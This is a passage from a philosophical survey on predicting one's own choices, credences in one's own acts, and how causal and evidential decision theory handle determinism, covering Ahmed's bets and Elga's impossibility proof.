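Scriven thought the argument showed that no amount of information about a defiant person could imply what she will do. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the information implies with what a predictor can work out and deliver, since delivering a prediction is a physical event with its own effects. In a deterministic world, the past fixes both the delivered prediction, P, and the action, A. An observer outside the world can write down a further prediction, P\*, that equals A, because P\* has no effect on anything. A predictor inside the world has only P, and the past has already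 fixed whether P equals A. P can equal A, and always would if the box did whatever it was told it would do. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on it.

In a series of papers from 1960 onwards, Donald MacKay used the same puzzle to argue for free will. He held that a prediction about a person is true only if it would stay true whether or not she heard and believed it. No prediction of a human choice meets this standard, so he concluded that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible, and they seem right. A prediction that a person never hears isn't false just because hearing it would have made her act differently.

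Ismael asks why anyone expected a deterministic world to allow a perfect predictor inside it. In Newton's physics, no list of past events fixes what happens next, because the pull of a body not on the list might change the result. The list fixes the future only together with the fact that nothing else exists, which nobody inside the world could establish by collecting more events. In relativity, no influence travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. What the woman does a second from now could therefore depend on events anywhere within that distance that have not yet had time to affect her or anyone beside her.

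This second limit rules out certainty for every predictor inside the world, including one who never announces a prediction, but it allows very good guesses, since distant events rarely affect which bill a person takes. The argument about the box applies only to announced predictions, but it would apply even to a predictor who somehow had all the information.

What follows from the box is therefore quite narrow. If it is going to flash red, the prediction "red" is true, and someone in the next room can know this and write it down. But nobody can deliver that prediction to the box in time without making it false. Even this depends on how the box takes in its predictions, since a box that reads only what comes through one slot won't react to a correct note taped to its lid. A person can recognise a prediction in almost any form, but few people are contrary all the time. The speaker at the table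 will usually be right about the woman. (The same trick reappears in programs that defy any proof of what they will do, and in Jessica Taylor's case for a first-personal physics.)

### Defiance and the sense of openness

Ismael thinks that our ability to defy announced predictions helps to explain "why we think we are free". *The Paradox of Predictability*, an earlier chapter on the same puzzle, suggests that this ability makes our actions free in a concrete, practical sense. The physicist Seth Lloyd had argued instead that we think we are free because we can't, in general, find out what we will decide by any method easier than deciding. Ismael replies that the difficulty of the calculation doesn't matter. If a person could easily forecast her decision, she could still take the forecast as a reason to decide otherwise.

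Rummens and Cuypers doubt that the connection is so direct. Unpredictability is not sufficient for freedom, because the box has it, and it is not necessary either. If someone correctly predicts that I will help my neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and I see no good reason not to, the prediction does not make my helping any less free. They put more weight on "take-it-or-leave-it control", the ability to go along with a prediction or to reject it, for example after learning that the predictor is trying to manipulate you. A deterministic mechanism could work this way, so the ability is compatible with determinism, but Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that it is essential to free agency.

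Prediction is also probably not what worries people about determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* compares us to marionettes, and observes that the strings alarm us whether or not anyone can predict how we will move. The sense of openness doesn't seem to need a predictor either. If the woman is alone and has never thought of defying anybody, both bills still seem available to her. So the ability to defy predictions probably accompanies the sense of openness without explaining it.

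Ismael also proposes treating a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction, which fits ordinary decisions better. If an oracle that displays its answers on a screen is asked what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be true, so it is free to pick the answer whose effects it likes best. "What will I decide?" is the same kind of question for the person deciding. If the woman settles on the five, she can't be mistaken in thinking she has decided on it.

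This would explain why looking for evidence about one's own decision seems pointless, and it applies whether or not anyone has made a prediction. But she may still have such evidence. If she has taken the larger bill on each of the last hundred occasions, an onlooker should be nearly certain that she will take it again, and she knows her record as well as the onlooker does. Decision theorists disagree about whether she can share the onlooker's credence while she is choosing.

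### Betting on one's own act

Isaac Levi calls the view that an agent cannot predict her own choice "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probability at all. Most defenders of the view apply it only to the choice the agent is making now, and accept that she can predict what she will do next week.

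The strong thesis would make trouble for Jeffrey's framework, which assigns such probabilities. Rabinowicz thinks that evidential decision theorists could adapt by keeping credences in results *given* an act while leaving the credence in the act itself blank. But he points out that conditional credences can fill in the blank. Take Newcomb's problem, and suppose you think the predictor is 99 per cent reliable in both directions: 99 per cent of people who take one box were predicted to, 99 per cent of people predicted to take one box do so, and the same goes for taking both. If *a* is your credence that you will take one box and *b* your credence that the being predicted it, then

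*a* = 0.99*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*) and *b* = 0.99*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*).

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 0.5, so accepting those figures about the predictor commits you to a credence of one half in your own act. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that cases where CDT and its rivals disagree in this way are not proper decision problems.

The best-known arguments for the strong thesis concern bets. If someone would either buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 90/200. On a common view, her credence in rain is therefore 0.45. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that nobody has a betting rate for her own acts. In the earlier example, taking the ten is worth 8 to the woman, because it may be counterfeit, and taking the five is worth 5. Someone now offers her bets that she will take the five.

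| Price of the bet | Payment if she takes the five | Price ÷ payment | Value of buying it and taking the five | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Buy it and take the five |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Refuse it and take the ten |
| $90 | $100 | 0.90 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Buy it and take the five |

She accepts one bet at a rate of 0.67 but refuses another at the same rate, and she accepts a third at the worse rate of 0.90. Her decisions depend only on whether the net gain is more than 3, the difference between the two bills. Spohn inferred that if betting rates reveal credences, she has no credence about whether she will take the five.

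Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes she is certain to take the five once she has bet on it. If she had any doubt, she might refuse the bet. But the argument doesn't need this assumption. Suppose that before anyone mentions a bet, her credence that she will take the five is 0.05. At that credence, a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she takes the five would return only 75 cents on average. Once the bet is offered, she sees that she can gain by buying it and taking the five, so her credence that she will take the five rises to, say, 0.95. The average return is now $14.25, so she buys. A bookmaker who inferred her credence from the purchase would put it at two thirds or more, although it was 0.05 before he offered the bet.

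Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek draw the same lesson from this, though Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) is the best-known defence of the opposing view. Offering an agent a bet on her own act disturbs the credence the bet is supposed to measure, so her credences in her own acts are not betting rates. She may still have such credences. Similarly, a thermometer hot enough to warm the water would give a false reading, but the water had a temperature beforehand.

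The argument would also rule out credences about future acts, which Levi and Spohn both allow. If someone offers the woman a large bet today on what she will do next week, the offer changes what she will do then too. Rabinowicz considers keeping the distinction between present and future acts by imagining that she forgets each bet as soon as she makes it, so that it can't influence her later. A bet could then measure her credence about next week's act, but not about a choice she makes at the same moment as the bet, since she would have no time to forget it.

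Levi's betting argument starts from this simultaneous case. Suppose the woman can pay a price *p* for a bet that pays $1 if she takes the ten. She then has four options.

| | She buys the bet | She refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the ten | 8 + 1 − *p* | 8 |
| She takes the five | 5 − *p* | 5 |

At any price below $1, her best option is to buy the bet and take the ten, and at $1 she loses nothing by doing so. Levi concludes that her fair price is $1. If fair prices measure credences, she is already certain that she will take the ten.

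Rabinowicz replies that the agent is willing to buy the bet only as part of a package in which she also takes the ten. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Likewise, we can't infer from the agent's price for the package what she would pay for the bet on its own. Levi answers that the package is one of her options by hypothesis, so she can't doubt that she will take the ten if she chooses the package. He thinks that a bet "on its own" makes sense only where the act isn't up to her, and he has no objection to credences about such acts.

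Levi may be right about what it takes for the package to be an option, but his conclusion about prices doesn't establish one about credences. He grants that his argument depends on equating the two, and that an agent could coherently have credences in her options that don't guide her bets, though he calls such credences a "useless epiphenomenon". James Joyce replies in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that the price of a dollar reflects what she believes once she has settled on the ten. Before that, she may have been unsure, with her credence changing as she deliberated. The betting arguments thus show that bets are a poor way to measure these credences, but leave open whether she has any use for them.

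### Whether such credences do any work

Spohn also argues that the agent has no use for credences about her own acts. To decide between the bills, she needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like it. How likely she is to take the five is irrelevant. Even in Jeffrey's formula, where the credence in an act appears, it cancels out. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn still regards this as his main point. He grants that once she has evaluated her options she can easily predict which she will take, but the prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it.

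Rabinowicz and Hájek both note that these credences could be useless without being impossible or harmful. At most, Spohn has shown that a theorist may leave them out. Rabinowicz suggests a modest use for them: an agent with limited time may give less thought to options she is unlikely to take. Hájek points to theories of deliberation as a process, including one by Brian Skyrms, in which the agent's current inclination towards each act affects how she evaluates the acts at the next step. Spohn could answer that Skyrms's agents follow a simple rule for making up their minds and are not fully Bayesian.

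Joyce concedes that an agent's credences about her own acts do nothing to justify a choice, but he thinks she needs them to see an act as hers to perform. To see it that way, she must have beliefs about what her decisions would cause. Those beliefs require credences about her decisions, and he argues that she can't have these without also having credences about her acts. Herrmann reaches a similar view. On his account, an act is marked as the agent's own by the way her credence in it follows its desirability as she learns, so without such credences she couldn't tell her options from events she doesn't control. If either is right, Spohn's argument assumes a list of options that the agent would have needed these credences to draw up.

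### Certainty of one's own rationality

Levi has an argument that doesn't rely on bets, and Herrmann considers it the strongest on that side. Suppose the woman knows that the ten is worth more to her and is certain that she will choose rationally.

- She is then certain that she won't take the five.
- If she is certain that she won't take the five, taking it is no longer a possibility for her, and so it is not an option.
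- Her only remaining option is the rational one.
- The principle "take the bill with the higher expected utility" therefore never rules anything out.

Levi describes this result as "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". A principle of choice is supposed to tell people which of their available options they shouldn't take. He concludes that the woman must not have credences about which option she will choose, since they would have to include this certainty. Frederic Schick showed in 1979 that the problem arises even if the agent doesn't think herself rational. If she knows that she always takes whichever bill is on the left, she knows which bill she will take, and the other stops being an option in the same way.

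Hájek replies that a rational agent needn't be certain that she is rational. He also notes that a principle of choice can still apply when two acts tie for best. Herrmann thinks these replies are too limited, because choice would then exist only for people who doubt their own rationality or who have nothing at stake between their options. That objection is fair for an ideal agent. But no actual person is certain of always choosing rationally, and even a small doubt leaves the five possible, so Hájek's first reply seems good enough for actual people.

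Hájek also denies that certainty removes an option. Even if you are certain that you will choose the red wine, he says, you can still choose the white. Joyce defends the same claim in more detail, arguing that an agent may have to consider an act in deciding even if she doesn't think it might happen. Normally, being certain that something won't happen is a good reason to ignore it. But the woman's evidence that she won't take the five is her own decision not to, and nothing outside her prevents her from changing that decision. If she changed it, she would no longer have that evidence. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, adds that an agent can create evidence about her immediate acts that outweighs any earlier correlation between those acts and the state of the world.

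Joyce states what it is to see an act as under one's control in a condition he calls Efficacy. Let dA be the proposition that the agent's deliberation will end in a decision to do A. Then Efficacy requires

P(A \ dA) = 1.

The backslash marks a causal probability, the credence that A would result if dA came about, rather than the usual credence in A given dA. The condition has to hold for every act in the set the agent is choosing from. It fails for someone falling out of a helicopter, who isn't certain that she would stay in the air if she decided to. The woman at the table has a choice between the bills if she is certain that her hand would go to whichever one she decided on. This is demanding, because if she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that her hand will slip, the probability is 0.98 and the condition fails.

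On Joyce's view, the woman can meet the condition for the five while being certain that she won't decide to take it. Herrmann objects that this requires an option the agent believes is impossible, and austerity keeps such options out of her model. Joyce allows her to drop the certainty and change her mind, but she is certain that this change of belief will never occur. Herrmann thinks Joyce's view comes "dangerously close to libertarian free will", the view that people have a basic power to do otherwise that the laws of nature and the past don't settle. He makes the same complaint about Hájek, who simply asserts that the agent can choose the white wine.

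The charge about free will seems too strong. An engineer can be certain that no vehicle heavier than 40 tonnes will ever cross a bridge and still know that the bridge would collapse under 400 tonnes. She doesn't have to believe in spooky powers to know this, and neither does Joyce's agent to believe what she does about her hand. Herrmann can still insist on austerity, but then his model has no place for the engineer's belief either. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an agent may use counterfactuals that start from something she is certain is false.

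Herrmann answers Levi that both sides are right, but about different times. While the woman still has something to learn, such as whether the ten is counterfeit, she is deliberating, and deliberation requires credences in acts. Once she has nothing left to learn, Levi is right that only one act remains. Herrmann notes that most replies to Levi overlook this last moment. When Hájek says he is confident, but not certain, that he will choose the red wine, he is predicting a choice he has yet to make. Herrmann concludes that we can save deliberation but not "a moment of genuine choice", at which the agent could do something other than what she does.

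I see no way around this conclusion for an ideal agent who accepts austerity, but it is less of a loss than it sounds. By the last moment the woman has finished comparing the bills, and the ability to take the worse one anyway would not obviously be worth having. But if she asks at that moment why she isn't taking the five, the natural answer is that taking it would have left her worse off. That answer describes a possibility that Herrmann's model no longer contains.

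### Acts without causes in the agent's own model

Spohn bases an account of free will on the exclusion of act credences. On the standard way of deriving causal relations from probabilities, a variable can have causes in a model only if the model includes probabilities for it. If an agent's decision model has no probabilities for her present acts, it has no causes for them either. Spohn concludes that from the agent's practical, first-person perspective her acts are uncaused, and in this sense free. He says it would be "silly to deny" that they are caused, and perhaps determined, from an observer's perspective.

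The two models are clearly compatible if the agent's model only leaves something out. A household budget can treat the family's income as given and omit the fact that an employer sets it, and this omission doesn't make the budget wrong. Spohn gets the agent's model by taking the observer's complete diagram and deleting the arrows that lead into the act. In causal modelling this is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts its dependence on its usual causes.

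But Spohn also says that people who call their actions "first causes" speak the truth from the first-person perspective, and he denies that the observer's perspective is primary. He argues that the observer needs the agent's perspective. Psychologists explain behaviour partly by comparing it with what a rational person would do, and what rationality requires is a normative question. Even a demon who knew the position of every particle would need our concepts of happiness or of a good reason before it could say which particles amounted to happiness or a good reason. Spohn thinks the demon couldn't fully grasp the normative concepts without taking up a normative perspective itself.

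This may well show that a complete psychology has to include norms, but it doesn't show that any act is a first cause. A psychologist could agree that we need the idea of a rational choice to understand what the woman is doing, and add, as Spohn accepts, that her beliefs and desires caused her to do it. From her own perspective, she still doesn't need to know the causes of her act in order to decide, but that is a weaker claim than that it has none. Spohn also recognises that this part of his account covers only freedom to do what one wants. For freedom in what one wants, he relies on people's ability to evaluate and influence how their desires may change, as when someone avoids a drug because he doesn't want to start craving it.

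The omission can also affect what the agent should do. In Newcomb's problem, an observer's diagram might have arrows from your earlier brain state to both the being's prediction and your act. To the observer, your taking one box is good evidence that the million is there. If you delete the arrow into your act, the act is no longer evidence about the prediction, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 better. Spohn welcomes this result because he thinks causal decision theory is correct. But you may know the observer's diagram too, and then you would be leaving out a connection you believe is real.

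## Choosing when the laws and the past fix the choice

When Spohn's agent deletes the arrow into her own act, she imagines acting differently while the past stays the same. If the world is deterministic, no possible world with the same laws and the same past contains a different act. If the woman who in fact takes the ten had taken the five instead, either the past would have been different or the actual laws would not have held.

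She can ignore this when she compares the bills, because a genuine five is worth five dollars either way. But causal decision theorists need to settle which of the two would have changed, since a common version of their theory values an act by what would happen if one performed it:

U(*a*) = Σ Cr(if I did *a*, *o* would result) × u(*o*), summed over the outcomes *o*.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets whose payoffs depend on the laws and the past, and causal decision theory (CDT) seems to give badly wrong answers about them.

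### Small miracles and different pasts

David Lewis published the standard account of such counterfactuals in 1979. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* illustrates the kind of counterfactual Lewis had in mind with the example of Fred, who stands at the edge of a roof and then steps down without jumping. "If Fred had jumped, he would have died" seems true. Someone who knows that Fred isn't suicidal might object that he would have jumped only if there had been a net below him, and so would have lived. This objection also makes sense, but it reasons backwards from the jump to an earlier difference. Lewis thought that only counterfactuals like the first, which hold the past fixed, tell us what an act would cause.

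To keep the past fixed under determinism, Lewis allowed the laws to differ slightly. In the nearest world where the woman takes the five, everything matches the actual world until shortly before she reaches out. Then a few nerve cells fire that would not have fired under the actual laws, and from that moment events follow the actual laws again. Lewis called this departure a small miracle because it violates our laws, though it doesn't violate the laws of the imagined world.

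Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman keep the laws and let the past vary instead, and some philosophers support this view with statistical mechanics. On their view, if the woman had taken the five, the world would have been different at every earlier time, though perhaps only in the exact arrangement of its particles. Dorr objects to miracles with the example of Frank, who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have spent his whole career defending a mistake.

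The rival view also has odd results. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, repeat Daniel Nolan's complaint that it sounds wrong to say that if I had dropped a cup, the early universe would have been different. Dorr answers that the differences would be tiny and would concern facts that hardly anybody tries to find out, whereas people spend their lives trying to discover the laws. This seems fair as a point about ordinary speech, but a decision theory also has to work for people who do care about such facts.

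### Ahmed's two bets

I give the first case in the form used in Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021). Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as Newton's laws, hold without exception. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by leaving your hand down. You get 1 if you are right and 0 if you are wrong, and you care about nothing else. If your credence in D is 0.99, you should obviously raise your hand.

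Lewis's counterfactuals lead CDT to the opposite advice.

- Suppose D is true and you raise your hand, so you win. If you had left it down, there would have been a small miracle, D would have been false, and you would have won by denying it.
- Suppose D is true and you leave your hand down, so you lose. If you had raised it, D would again have been false, and you would have lost by endorsing it.
- Suppose D is false and would be false whatever you did. Leaving your hand down wins and raising it loses.

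Leaving your hand down therefore wins wherever raising it would, and also in the third case. If your credence that you will raise your hand is 0.9 whether or not D is true, raising it is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and leaving it down is worth 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901. The difference of 0.01 is your credence that D is false, so CDT recommends denying D unless you are certain that D is true.

The second case is a bet on the past. Let F be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together entail that you leave your hand down. You are certain that determinism is true and that nothing you do now affects yesterday or the laws. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives these payoffs.

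| | F is true | F is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | $10 | −$1 |
| You leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

If *q* is your credence in F, then according to CDT raising your hand is worth 11*q* − 1 and leaving it down is worth 11*q* − 10. Raising it is worth $9 more whatever *q* is, so CDT recommends raising it. But F is true exactly when you leave your hand down, so you are certain to lose a dollar if you raise it and certain to win one if you don't. Kment compares raising your hand to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

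Both recommendations change if we hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. D would then be true whichever act you chose, so endorsing it is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. In the second case, F varies with your act, and leaving your hand down is worth $2 more than raising it.

However, Williamson and Sandgren construct a bet on history that causes the same trouble for this view. You are certain of determinism and nearly certain that the universe was once in some exact state, and you must endorse or deny that it was. If you endorse the claim and it is true, had you denied it, the past would have been different and the denial would have been correct. So denying the claim does no worse than endorsing it, although you are nearly certain that it is true. No actual evidence could make anyone so confident about the position of every particle, so a defender of Dorr might dismiss the case. Williamson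 and Sandgren reply that causal decision theorists rely on Newcomb's problem, which is also far-fetched.

### Elga's proof

A causal decision theorist might accept raising her hand in the bet on the past, since raising it does better whether F is true or false, just as taking both boxes does better in Newcomb's problem whatever the opaque box contains. She would then want only an account of supposing that also lets her endorse D in the first bet. Elga proves that a very wide family of theories contains no such account.

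Each theory in the family has a supposition function, a rule that turns an agent's credences, Cr, into her credences on the supposition that she takes an option A, written Cr<sub>A</sub>. Any rule is allowed if Cr<sub>A</sub> obeys the laws of probability and gives A a probability of 1. The value of A is the average value of the possible worlds, weighted by Cr<sub>A</sub>. The family includes EDT, for which Cr<sub>A</sub> is the agent's credences conditional on A, and the main versions of CDT. Ahmed had argued against several of these versions one at a time, which Elga likens to whack-a-mole. The new proof also covers theories that nobody has thought of yet.

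It uses the bet on the laws and a version of Newcomb's problem about the past. Your credence in D is above one half. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now. H doesn't require D to be true, so it could hold in a world with other laws. In the second case, you want H to be true, which is worth *M* to you, and you slightly prefer to leave your hand down, which is worth *T*.

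| Bet on the laws | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | 1 | 0 |
| You leave it down | 0 | 1 |

| Newcomb on the past | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | *M* | 0 |
| You leave it down | *M* + *T* | *T* |

If we read H as "the million is in the opaque box" and set *M* at 1,000,000 and *T* at 1,000, the second table is Newcomb's problem. Elga assumes for the sake of argument that you should raise your hand in the first case and leave it down in the second, for all positive values of *M* and *T*. Your credences are the same in both cases. Some supposition function must then assign probabilities as follows.

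| On the supposition that | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| You leave it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The two zeros follow from the meaning of H. If D and H are both true, you raise your hand, so there is no possible world where both are true and your hand is down. If D is true and H is false, the state of 1900 and the laws entail that you leave your hand down, so there is no possible world where D is true, H is false and your hand is up. Each row adds up to 1.

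The first case requires the value of raising your hand to be higher. Raising it wins if D is true, which has a supposed probability of *a*. Leaving it down wins if D is false, which has a supposed probability of *d* + *f*. So

*d* + *f* < *a*.

In the second case, raising your hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*), since *a* + *b* is the supposed probability of H. Leaving it down is worth *Md* + *T*, because you get *T* for certain. The second value must be higher, so

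*M*(*a* + *b*) < *Md* + *T*, and therefore *a* + *b* − *d* < *T*/*M*.

This must hold however small *T* is compared with *M*. The left side therefore can't be above zero, which means that

*a* ≤ *d* − *b*.

Together, the two results give *d* + *f* < *d* − *b*, so *f* + *b* < 0. This is impossible because *f* and *b* are probabilities, so no supposition function gives both verdicts.

Elga has a related result that shows more directly where the conflict lies. CDT tells you to hold fixed your opinions about whatever you can't influence, which here includes both D and H. Suppose your credence in D is 0.9 whichever option you consider. On the supposition that you raise your hand, H is true in every world where D is true, so H has a probability of at least 0.9. On the supposition that you leave it down, H is false in every world where D is true, so H has a probability of at most 0.1. So if your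 opinion about the laws stays fixed, your opinion about 1900 must vary with the option you suppose. The probability of H can be the same on both suppositions only if your credence in D is at most one half.

The argument concerns only what the agent believes, so it doesn't matter whether D is true. Neither result applies to someone who spreads her credence over many deterministic theories and gives none of them more than one half. Ahmed's bet on the past is still a problem for her, because F refers to the actual laws, whatever they are.

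Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds all three assumptions attractive and does not choose which to reject. One could deny that you should endorse D. Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that if laws only summarise what happens, a present choice has some influence over the laws. But it is hard to believe that a physicist should consider this influence when reporting her results. One could also look for a theory outside the family, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both verdicts Elga assumes but has counterexamples of its own. Most other replies give up the fixed past, the decision itself, or the assumption that every supposed situation is possible.

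### Letting the past vary as evidence

Evidential decision theorists have the easiest reply, because they never accepted the verdict about Newcomb on the past. Suppose your credence in D is 0.9 whichever option you take, *M* is 1,000,000 and *T* is 1,000. EDT then assigns a value of at least 900,000 to raising your hand and at most 101,000 to leaving it down, so it recommends raising it. It also recommends endorsing D in the first bet and leaving your hand down in the bet on F. Ahmed defends EDT and takes his cases to support it.

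The drawback is that EDT must treat the ordinary Newcomb problem the same way and recommend taking one box. Many people who would leave their hand down in the bet on F still think it right to take both boxes. They might be justified, because winning $10 in the bet on F is incompatible with what you are certain of, whereas the being in Newcomb's problem may have made a mistake, in which case you can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

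Kment tries to respect this difference. His principle is that when you deliberate, you should hold fixed every fact your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and consider each act only on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In the bet on F, raising your hand is compatible with the fixed facts only if F is false, so raising it is worth −$1 and leaving it down is worth $1. Considering the possibility of winning the $10 would be wishful thinking. Kment's principle is close to Herrmann's austerity, though Kment still uses causal facts to decide what to hold fixed.

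The principle combines the two older rules, EDT and CDT. It agrees with EDT if you are certain that facts beyond your influence settle what you do, and with CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you are uncertain, the value of an act is a weighted average of the values that EDT and CDT give it. The weights are set by your credence that such facts settle what you do, conditional on their leaving the act possible.

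Kment accepts some surprising results. Suppose you think the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99 per cent reliable, and your credence that the million is in the box is one half. As long as you are certain that the past leaves some chance of either choice, one box is worth $500,000 and two boxes are worth $501,000. These values stay the same even if you come to think that the past gives one of the choices a chance of 0.99, 0.999 or 0.9999. But once you are certain that the past determines your choice, the values jump to the ones EDT gives, $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump isn't surprising, because your credence about the million on the assumption that a given act is possible jumps at the same point. That explains how the formula produces the jump, but it is still hard to see why removing the last small chance of choosing otherwise should matter so much.

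His theory can also recommend betting on the less likely of two propositions. Suppose that exactly one of three blackboards carries a true message.

| Message | Your credence |
|---|---|
| D is true, and the past determines that you deny it | 0.6 |
| D is true, and the past determines that you endorse it | 0.1 |
| D is false, and you have a chance of 1/7 of endorsing it | 0.3 |

Your credence in D is 0.7, and learning whether you will endorse or deny D would not change it. EDT therefore recommends endorsing D. On Kment's rule, you assess endorsing D on the assumption that the second or third message is true, which makes D 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 likely. You assess denying D on the assumption that the first or third message is true, which makes the denial 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 likely to be correct. So on this rule you should deny D, even though you think it is more likely than not. Kment finds this plausible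 on reflection, because the first message can't help someone who endorses D. A reader who thinks that people should bet on what they believe will see it as a serious objection to the rule.

### Denying that there is a decision

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce replied that the argument for taking both boxes does not apply to the bet on the past. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, explain the reply in terms of how an agent divides up the possibilities. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", each of which leaves both acts open. If she instead used states such as "rain, and the laws determine that I take the umbrella", Joyce says, she would be engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". In the bet on the past, the payoffs depend on a proposition that settles the act, so the agent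 cannot divide up the possibilities in a way that leaves both acts open.

This keeps determinism compatible with ordinary choice. Howard Sobel's earlier reply did not, because he held that someone who thinks her act is predetermined can't consistently think she has two acts open to her. Sandgren and Williamson point out that this would make every choice by a convinced determinist incoherent. But on Joyce's version, whether the agent has a choice still depends on her interests. She has one if she cares about rain but may not if she cares about the laws, even though the same processes occur in her brain.

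A case with three acts also shows that a state can rule out an act without ending the decision.

| | State 1 (rules out act A) | State 2 (rules out act B) | State 3 (rules out act C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two acts possible, so you have something to decide. If you are confident of state 1, ordinary CDT recommends act A because it would yield 100 in that state. But state 1 rules out act A, and in the two states that allow it, act A yields nothing. Acts B and C each yield 10 in every state that allows them. It seems clear that you should take one of these, and we would miss this if we simply refused to count the case as a decision.

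Kment also objects to Joyce's view, which he reads as saying that if you are unsure whether determinism is true, you should evaluate your options on the assumption that it is false, because you have a choice only if it is false. Suppose you think determinism is very likely true. A bet on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. On the assumption that determinism is false, you should bet against it to win $1, even though you think you will very likely lose $1,000,000. If Joyce's view does generalise to cases where you are unsure about determinism, this result is a strong reason to reject it.

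### Keeping the past and the laws

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep using counterfactuals but ignore some of them. Their example is Simone, who is certain of determinism and has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she will not bet. She therefore knows that she could bet and win only if the laws were different, so even if it is true that she would very probably win a car if she bet, that gives her no reason to bet.

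Their rule, selective causal decision theory, excludes each combination of an act and a state that the agent knows would break the laws. For each act, it divides her remaining credence among the states that are left and calculates expected utility as usual. If Simone bets, the only result left is that she loses $10, so she should refuse. The rule also recommends leaving your hand down in the bet on F. In the ordinary Newcomb problem it still recommends taking both boxes, even to a determinist, who knows that some combinations would break the laws but not which ones, and so excludes none.

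This leaves open how sure she has to be that a combination would break the laws before she excludes it. If she is only 99 per cent certain, she might keep it, exclude it because her credence has passed some threshold, or exclude it only if she knows that it would break them. Sandgren and Williamson don't choose between these policies. The first makes a very small doubt decisive, as Kment's theory does, and the second needs a threshold that may look arbitrary.

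The selective rule doesn't help with the bet on the laws, because there you don't know which act D would rule out. Williamson and Sandgren offer two further repairs for this case. One, following Nolan, allows impossible worlds. The nearest world where you leave your hand down can then have the same past and laws as the actual world, although together they entail that your hand goes up. Since D would be true whichever act you took, endorsing it is worth 0.99. Elga's proof no longer applies, because the two zeros in the table require every supposed world to be possible.

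One has to stop the impossibility from spreading, or the nearest world where you leave your hand down might be one where you also raise it, since that would match the actual world in one more respect. Williamson and Sandgren therefore count a world as further away the more impossible things happen in it. They prefer a single break at the moment of choice, after which events go on as normally as possible. Schwarz suggested something similar in 2014 but worried about how to value an inconsistent outcome. This worry seems more serious for decision theory than for the study of language, because an agent has to assign a number to what she imagines.

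The other repair reinterprets the bet as one about the actual world. Imagining that you leave your hand down may require imagining a world where D is false, but you are still betting on whether D is true in the actual world. This avoids impossible worlds and fits what a scientist means when she endorses a law. But someone could insist that the bet is not about the actual world in this sense. Williamson and Sandgren answer that such a bet would not be a coherent decision, because it would violate the reasonable condition that states must not depend on the act. This answer makes limited use of the reply they rejected when Joyce offered it.

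Neither repair is enough without the selective rule. Suppose a physicist tells you that D, if true, determines that you will not endorse it. The repaired CDT would still recommend endorsing D, although you could never win by doing so. Even both repairs and the rule together seem to fail in a case of Kment's about a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 0.6 probability of landing tails. If you raise your hand, you win $1 if F is true or the coin landed heads. If you leave it down, you win $1 if F is true and the coin landed tails. F is true only if you leave your hand down, so raising it wins with probability 0.4 and leaving it down wins with probability 0.6.

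On Kment's reading, the selective rule excludes nothing, because both winning and losing are compatible with the laws whichever act you take. If your credence in F is one half, the rule gives raising your hand a value of 0.7 and leaving it down a value of 0.3. One could apply the rule more finely by excluding "F and tails" when considering raising your hand, and "not F and tails" when considering leaving it down. But this changes the values only to about 0.57 and 0.43, which still favour the wrong act.

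Dmitri Gallow has also proposed a theory of counterfactuals with neither miracles nor changes to the past. Elga's second result limits what any such theory can offer a decision-maker. If her credence in D is above one half, she would need something other than an ordinary probability function over possible worlds to keep her opinions about both D and H fixed.

### Letting the supposition depend on the problem

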